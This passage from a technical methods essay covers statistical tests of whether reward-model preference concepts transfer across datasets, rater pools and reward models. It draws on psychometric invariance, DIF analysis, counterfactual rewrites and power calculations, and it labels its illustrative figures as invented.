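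Next, the analyst counts how many target pairs differ on each concept. Movva and colleagues excluded concepts that occurred in fewer than 5% of a dataset's pairs, but in a transfer test each such exclusion counts as a result. If eight of 20 source concepts fall below 5% on the target, variation has failed to transfer for 40% of the concepts. None of these steps requires preference labels from the target.

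### Three predictors on the same pairs

The analyst now splits the target's labelled pairs into training and test sets and compares three predictors on the test set. The AUCs in this example are invented.

| Predictor | Concepts from | Weights from | AUC on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Source | Source | 0.62 |
| Refitted | Source | Target | 0.66 |
| New extraction | Target | Target | 0.68 |

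The frozen predictor beats chance by 0.12 and the new extraction beats chance by 0.18, so the retained share is 0.12 / 0.18, or 67%. Refitting the weights recovers 0.04 of the 0.06 shortfall, so that part comes from the weights and the other 0.02 comes from the set of concepts. With refitted weights, the retained share is 0.16 / 0.18, or 89%. A developer with these results would probably keep the old list of concepts and collect enough labels to refit the weights.

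Poor detection may explain part of the 0.02 gap in AUC, because refitting the weights can't fix a detector that misses, for example, half the jokes. To find out, the analyst can have people label the source concepts in a sample of the target pairs, then refit the weights to those labels. If the AUC on that sample is 0.01 higher than with the frozen detectors, about half of the gap comes from poor detection and the rest from concepts missing from the source list.

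The refitted predictor and the new extraction need the same target labels for training. With only a few hundred labels, the new extraction may do worse than the old list, so the comparison is worth repeating with different numbers of labels.

AUC also misses uniform changes in how much the concepts matter, because it depends only on how a predictor ranks the pairs. If every concept mattered half as much to the new raters, the frozen weights would rank the pairs just as well, but the predicted probabilities would be too extreme. The analyst should also report the average log loss used in reward model training, which penalizes this error.

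With 2,000 test pairs, an AUC near 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.012. Differences between predictors are usually less noisy, because all three are tested on the same pairs, but a difference of 0.02 is still small. The analyst can measure how much the decomposition varies by resampling the test data many times and recomputing the whole decomposition each time. If each rater labelled many pairs, the analyst should resample raters instead of single pairs.

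### Baselines

A retained share of 67% can overstate how well the concepts transfer. Suppose length alone has an AUC of 0.58 on the target. Above that baseline, the frozen concepts add 0.04 and the new ones add 0.10, so the frozen concepts retain only 40% of what a new extraction would add.

The analyst can also compare the source list with random concepts by drawing the same number of descriptions from an unrelated dataset's list, applying them with the same kind of detector and refitting their weights on the target. If these reach an AUC of 0.65, the source list's 0.66 is little evidence that its particular concepts transferred, since broad descriptions of good answers would have done about as well.

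The analyst should also repeat the extraction on the source with a different random seed. If the two resulting concept lists, both with refitted weights, score 0.66 and 0.64 on the target, changing the seed shifts the score by as much as the 0.02 attributed to the concept set. Averaging over ten or twenty seeds would give a more reliable estimate of the concept set's effect.

### Crossing rater pools with reward models

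These comparisons still can't show why a weight changed if the target differs from the source in its prompts, responses and raters. A crossed design separates these causes by having every rater pool label the same pairs, under the same instructions and in the same interface, and every reward model score them. The analyst can refit the regression to each source of labels, as Calderon and colleagues did, so the detectors need to run on each pair only once.

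At least two raters from each pool should judge every pair, so that the analyst can compare disagreement between the pools with disagreement inside them. Weights need the same comparison. If the weights from two random halves of one pool correlate at 0.80, a correlation of 0.78 between two equally small samples from different pools is no evidence that the pools differ.

To separate the labels' influence on a reward model from the base model's, the analyst can train one reward model for each combination of rater pool and base model, using the same pairs throughout. This table shows invented weights on jokes for four such models.

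| Base model | Labels from pool 1 | Labels from pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Gemma | −0.4 | 0.3 |

Changing the labels raises the weight by 0.7 and changing the base model raises it by 0.1, so nearly all the difference in this example comes from the raters. If the Gemma model had a weight of −0.4 with either pool's labels, it would have failed to learn the second pool's preference for jokes.

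Results from one set of pairs apply only to similar prompts and responses. The same raters should also judge a second set, with responses from different chatbots or from the same chatbot given different instructions. If the weights change between the two sets, the raters' general tastes can't explain the change.

### How many pairs the comparison needs

Suppose a reply that jokes more than its rival wins 57% of the time in one pool and 50% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the analyst needs the following number of joke pairs from each pool:

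n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.57 × 0.43 + 0.50 × 0.50] / (0.57 − 0.50)² ≈ 790

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square brackets contain the variance of one choice in each pool. The test can use only pairs whose responses differ on the concept, so if 10% of pairs do, each pool must label about 7,900 pairs. In Movva and colleagues' results, responses differ in Markdown formatting in 45% of LMArena pairs, so testing that concept would require about 1,800 pairs per pool. Responses differ in whether they give substantive information about abortion in 4% of PRISM pairs, which raises the requirement to nearly 20,000.

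A published win-rate effect of 7 points is smaller than the difference in this example. The effect is the gap between a response's chance of winning when it has more of the concept and its chance when it has less. These chances add up to 100% on average, so a 7-point effect means 53.5% against 46.5%. Distinguishing a pool with a 53.5% win rate from one with no preference takes about 3,200 pairs per pool that contain the concept. HH-RLHF's preference for direct advice over clarifying questions has a 7-point effect and occurs in 24% of pairs, so the test needs roughly 13,000 pairs per pool.

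Testing many concepts also requires more data. If the analyst tests 20 concepts and divides the significance level by 20 to avoid false alarms, the original example needs about 1,500 joke pairs per pool instead of 790.

Having both pools label the same pairs reduces the number of pairs needed, because each pair serves as its own comparison. If raters from different pools agree on 63% of the joke pairs, about 585 pairs are enough.

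Labels from the same rater are not independent, and this can matter more than anything else. The usual correction multiplies the sample by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of relevant labels per rater and ρ is the correlation between labels from the same person. Suppose raters' personal win rates for jokes have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points within each pool. Then ρ is about 0.01 / 0.25, or 0.04. With 20 joke pairs per rater, the sample must grow by a factor of 1.76, to about 1,400 joke pairs from 70 raters per pool. However many labels each person supplies, the example needs at least 32 raters per pool.

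### Measurement invariance

Psychologists face a similar problem when they compare questionnaire scores across countries or age groups. *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting* (Putnick and Bornstein, 2016) describes measurement invariance as a construct having the same structure and meaning for different groups. Without it, a difference in scores may reflect the questionnaire rather than a real difference between the groups.

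The standard model treats each answer as an imperfect measurement of a hidden trait:

x = ν + λη + ε

Here x is the answer to one question, η is the trait and ε is error. The loading λ is the amount by which the answer rises with the trait, and the intercept ν is the average answer of someone at the zero point of the trait. For concepts, η would be how much a response really jokes, and x would be one detector's reading. Researchers test invariance by holding more and more of the model equal across groups and checking whether it still fits. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* describes three levels:

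| Level | What must be equal | What it means for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions measure the trait | The same detectors respond to jokes in both datasets |
| Metric | Also the loadings | A unit of joking means the same in both, so weights per unit are comparable |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average amounts of joking are comparable |

All three levels concern detection, so they don't require raters to like jokes equally. Similarly, a depression questionnaire can work in two countries with different rates of depression. Metric invariance lets us interpret a change in the concept weight as a change in preferences, because it makes unstandardized regression coefficients comparable. This is another reason to keep the source's scale.

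Scalar invariance matters less for preference pairs. If a detector scores every Reddit comment half a point too high for humour, the error cancels when the analyst subtracts one comment's score from the other's. But the same error would still distort a comparison of how often jokes appear in Reddit comments and chatbot replies.

Some researchers add a fourth level, at which the error variance must also be equal. *Harmonisation of assessments of attention, social, emotional, and behaviour problems* notes that most studies skip it because it doesn't affect comparisons of average trait levels. Tests of concept transfer need it, because the regressions use the detector's raw reading, and errors in that reading shrink the estimated weight. Suppose real joking accounts for 80% of the variance in a detector's readings on the source and 40% on the target. If the raters gave joking a true weight of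 −0.5 on both, the regressions would estimate roughly −0.4 on the source and −0.2 on the target.

The analogy fails in two further ways. A questionnaire has several questions for each trait, whereas most extraction methods have one detector per concept. The analyst can't estimate loadings or errors from a single detector, so testing invariance would require several, such as an SAE feature, two different LLM judges and a human reader. Also, a trait belongs to the person who answers the questions, while a concept belongs to a text, so invariance is in doubt only when the texts change.

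### Differential item functioning

Testing organizations have a related method for finding exam questions that people from two groups have different chances of answering correctly even when their ability is the same. This difference is called differential item functioning (DIF). *Child development with the D-score* gives the example of climbing stairs, which two equally able children may do differently because only one grew up with stairs.

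Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, distinguish DIF from impact, which is the overall difference between the groups' results, and stress the need to "compare the comparable". For jokes, the comparable cases are pairs in which the joking reply is equally good in other respects. In this invented example, the two pools judged different pairs:

| The joking reply is otherwise | Pool 1 chose it | Pool 2 chose it |
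|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 20 of 100 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
| Stronger | 240 of 400 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| All pairs | 260 of 500 (52%) | 140 of 500 (28%) |

The two pools behave identically within each row of comparable pairs. The first pool seems to like jokes much more overall only because most of the jokes it saw came with good advice.

Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, discuss a method that combines such rows into a single odds ratio:

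odds ratio = Σₖ (aₖdₖ / nₖ) / Σₖ (bₖcₖ / nₖ)

In row k, a and b are how many times the first pool chose and rejected the joking reply, c and d are the corresponding counts for the second pool, and n is the row's total. Here both sums are 12.8 + 19.2 = 32, so the odds ratio is 1 and there is no DIF.

An analyst can also use logistic regression:

Pr(y = 1) = σ(α + βz + δq + κgz)

where q is how much better response A is in other respects, and g is 0 for the first pool and 1 for the second. The coefficient κ is the difference between the pools' weights on jokes. *State of the psychometric methods* distinguishes uniform DIF, which favours one group at every level of the trait, from non-uniform DIF, in which the question's relation to the trait differs between the groups. The counterpart for jokes would be a pool that likes them more than the other does only when the advice is good. To detect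 this, the analyst adds terms that let the effect of a joke depend on q, separately for each pool.

The weak point is q, because a reply about flat bread has no equivalent of the total score that schools usually use to match students. If the analyst uses a reward model trained on the first pool's choices, that pool's tastes determine which pairs count as comparable. The crossed design avoids this problem because it compares each pair with itself. Even then, DIF is only a statistical difference. *Performance differences with and without differential item functioning* notes that DIF alone doesn't make a question biased, because bias also requires an explanation of where the difference comes from. Similarly, a non-zero κ shows that two pools weigh a concept differently but not why.

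### Rewriting one concept in a response

All the tests so far use naturally occurring responses, so a concept's weight may come from something that tends to accompany it. A more direct test changes only the concept in a response and keeps everything else the same. It can also add variation that the target data lacks, for example by adding jokes to PRISM replies.

It is hard to rewrite a response so that only one attribute changes. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) wanted to measure how much such a change alters a reward model's score on average. They told GPT-4o to change one attribute of each response and nothing else, but it also corrected typos. In one test they used film reviews and an attribute that should have no effect, whether the review begins with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. It scored −5.6 after GPT-4o rewrote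 it to start with a consonant and also corrected the typos. Comparing the two scores makes an opening vowel appear to lower the score by two points.

They solve this by rewriting the response a second time, back to the original attribute, and comparing the two rewrites. The twice-rewritten review began with a vowel again, had no typos and also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect was zero. As the team added more typos, the estimates from single rewrites and simple averages grew more wrong, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero.

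Reber and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased if the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score doesn't depend on the attribute. Jokes probably violate the first condition, since adding one makes a reply longer and removing one makes it shorter. The double rewrite would then still mix the effect of jokes with that of length. An analyst can look for such problems by running all the frozen detectors on both versions and checking whether any reading except the one for jokes has changed. Even if nothing else has changed, the comparison measures the effect of jokes written by GPT-4o, which may be better or worse than those in the target.

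On real reward models, simple averages gave much larger estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than double rewrites did. One model was designed to correct another's biases, including a bias towards length, and the double rewrites suggested that it had improved less than it seemed. Apparent differences between reward models can therefore be partly artefacts of the test data.

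The average effect also depends on which responses the analyst starts from. Suppose a joke adds 0.1 to the score of responses that already contain one, where it presumably fits, and would subtract 0.5 if inserted into the others. If half the responses in a dataset contain a joke, the average effect is −0.2. If 5% do, it is −0.47, even though the reward model is the same. The analyst should therefore report the effects of adding and removing a concept separately.

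*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2025) uses rewrites to test when a reward model changes its choice. For each of 15 attributes, GPT-4o identifies the relevant words, then makes the preferred response worse on that attribute or the rejected one better. If these edits often reverse the choice, the model is sensitive to that attribute. However, reversal rates are hard to compare across settings. An edit that lowers the preferred response's score by 0.5 reverses the choice if the two scores differ by 0.3 but not if they differ by 2, so a dataset of pairs with similar scores will make any reward model look sensitive.

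Score changes also need a common scale, because doubling all of a model's scores doubles the effect of every edit without changing which response scores higher. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) rescale a reference model's scores until its average gap between paired responses matches that of the model under study. They set the scale using one group of prompts and measure the effects of edits using another. The same adjustment would let an analyst compare how much an added joke changes the scores of two reward models.

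### Writing for one judge and scoring with another

In Judge Hack, Calderon and colleagues had an LLM write answers guided by a judge's own top concepts. An untested variant would check whether one judge prefers answers guided by another judge's concepts. The LLM would answer each question once without guidance and once each with GPT-4o's top four concepts, QRM's top four, and four control concepts. Both judges would then compare each guided answer with the unguided one.

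In the original experiment, with GPT-4o-mini as the writer, QRM's own concepts beat random ones by 11 points. If GPT-4o's concepts beat random ones by 8 points with QRM as the judge, they would provide almost three quarters of that advantage. The control concepts should be as general as the top concepts and have weights near zero for both judges, unlike the random concepts used originally.

A high share could still mean only that both judges prefer good answers. The most informative concepts are those whose weights have opposite signs for the two judges. Suppose informality has a positive weight for GPT-4o and a negative one for QRM. If GPT-4o prefers the informal answers and QRM prefers the others, the two judges weigh informality differently. If both prefer the informal answers, at least one of the estimated weights probably reflected something other than informality. The analyst should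 also run the frozen detectors on the new answers to check that the writer followed its instructions, because every concept would look unimportant if it hadn't.

### Leakage between source and target

Transfer looks better than it is if the source and target share data. Djuhera and colleagues built UltraMix by selecting pairs from five open datasets, including UltraFeedback. Concepts from UltraFeedback would apply well to UltraMix partly because some of the pairs are the same. Reward models can have the same problem. Djuhera and colleagues checked preference labels with a reward model trained on a mixture of preference datasets, so an analyst would have to find out whether the source was in that mixture before treating the model as a new target.

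Datasets collected separately can still share prompts, because many people ask chatbots the same things. Lin and colleagues tested their reward models on 22,561 pairs whose prompts didn't occur in the training data. An analyst should also remove near-duplicates, which can be found by comparing prompt embeddings, and keep all the pairs from one conversation on the same side of any split. The analyst can measure the effect of the overlap by calculating the retained share with and without the overlapping pairs. If the share falls from 67% to 50% when those pairs are removed, the higher figure was partly due to leakage.

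The list of concepts must not draw on the target data either. Calderon and colleagues left out one domain at a time when fitting the weights, but their list of concepts still drew on the omitted domain. Choosing the dictionary size or selecting interesting concepts after seeing target results also lets the target influence which concepts are tested. LLM judges are harder to control because a judge may have been trained on both datasets. Collecting new target pairs would reduce that risk.

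### Showing that two weights are equal

Two pools may differ even if a test finds no significant difference between them. Suppose the true win rates for jokes are 57% and 50%, and the analyst has 200 joke pairs from each pool. The test has only about a 29% chance of detecting the difference. If the observed difference is one point, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −9 to 11 points, which is compatible with both close agreement and a large conflict.

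To support a claim of equality, the analyst must set a limit in advance on how large a difference can be before it matters, then show that the true difference is smaller. If that limit is 7 points, the usual procedure requires the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie between −7 and 7. When the pools are equal, about 870 joke pairs per pool are needed for an 80% chance of passing, or about 4,800 if the limit is 3 points.

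In very large samples, even trivial differences become statistically significant. Psychologists who test measurement invariance therefore also look at how much the model's fit worsens. *Determinants of higher education teachers' intention to use technology-based exams* cites a common rule that one index of fit may fall by at most 0.01.

The analyst also has to test whether reward models respond equally to a concept, because two models can be equally accurate and still respond differently to it. Lin and colleagues trained reward models on identical pairs and varied only how confident the training labels were. The models' accuracy stayed within one percentage point of a model trained with ordinary labels, and a formal equivalence test confirmed this. But their responses to edits of length, sentiment and agreement differed. With the standard training formula, one way of assigning the confidence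 levels weakened these responses by about 4% of the ordinary model's average score gap, while shuffling the same levels among similar pairs weakened them by about 10% of that gap.
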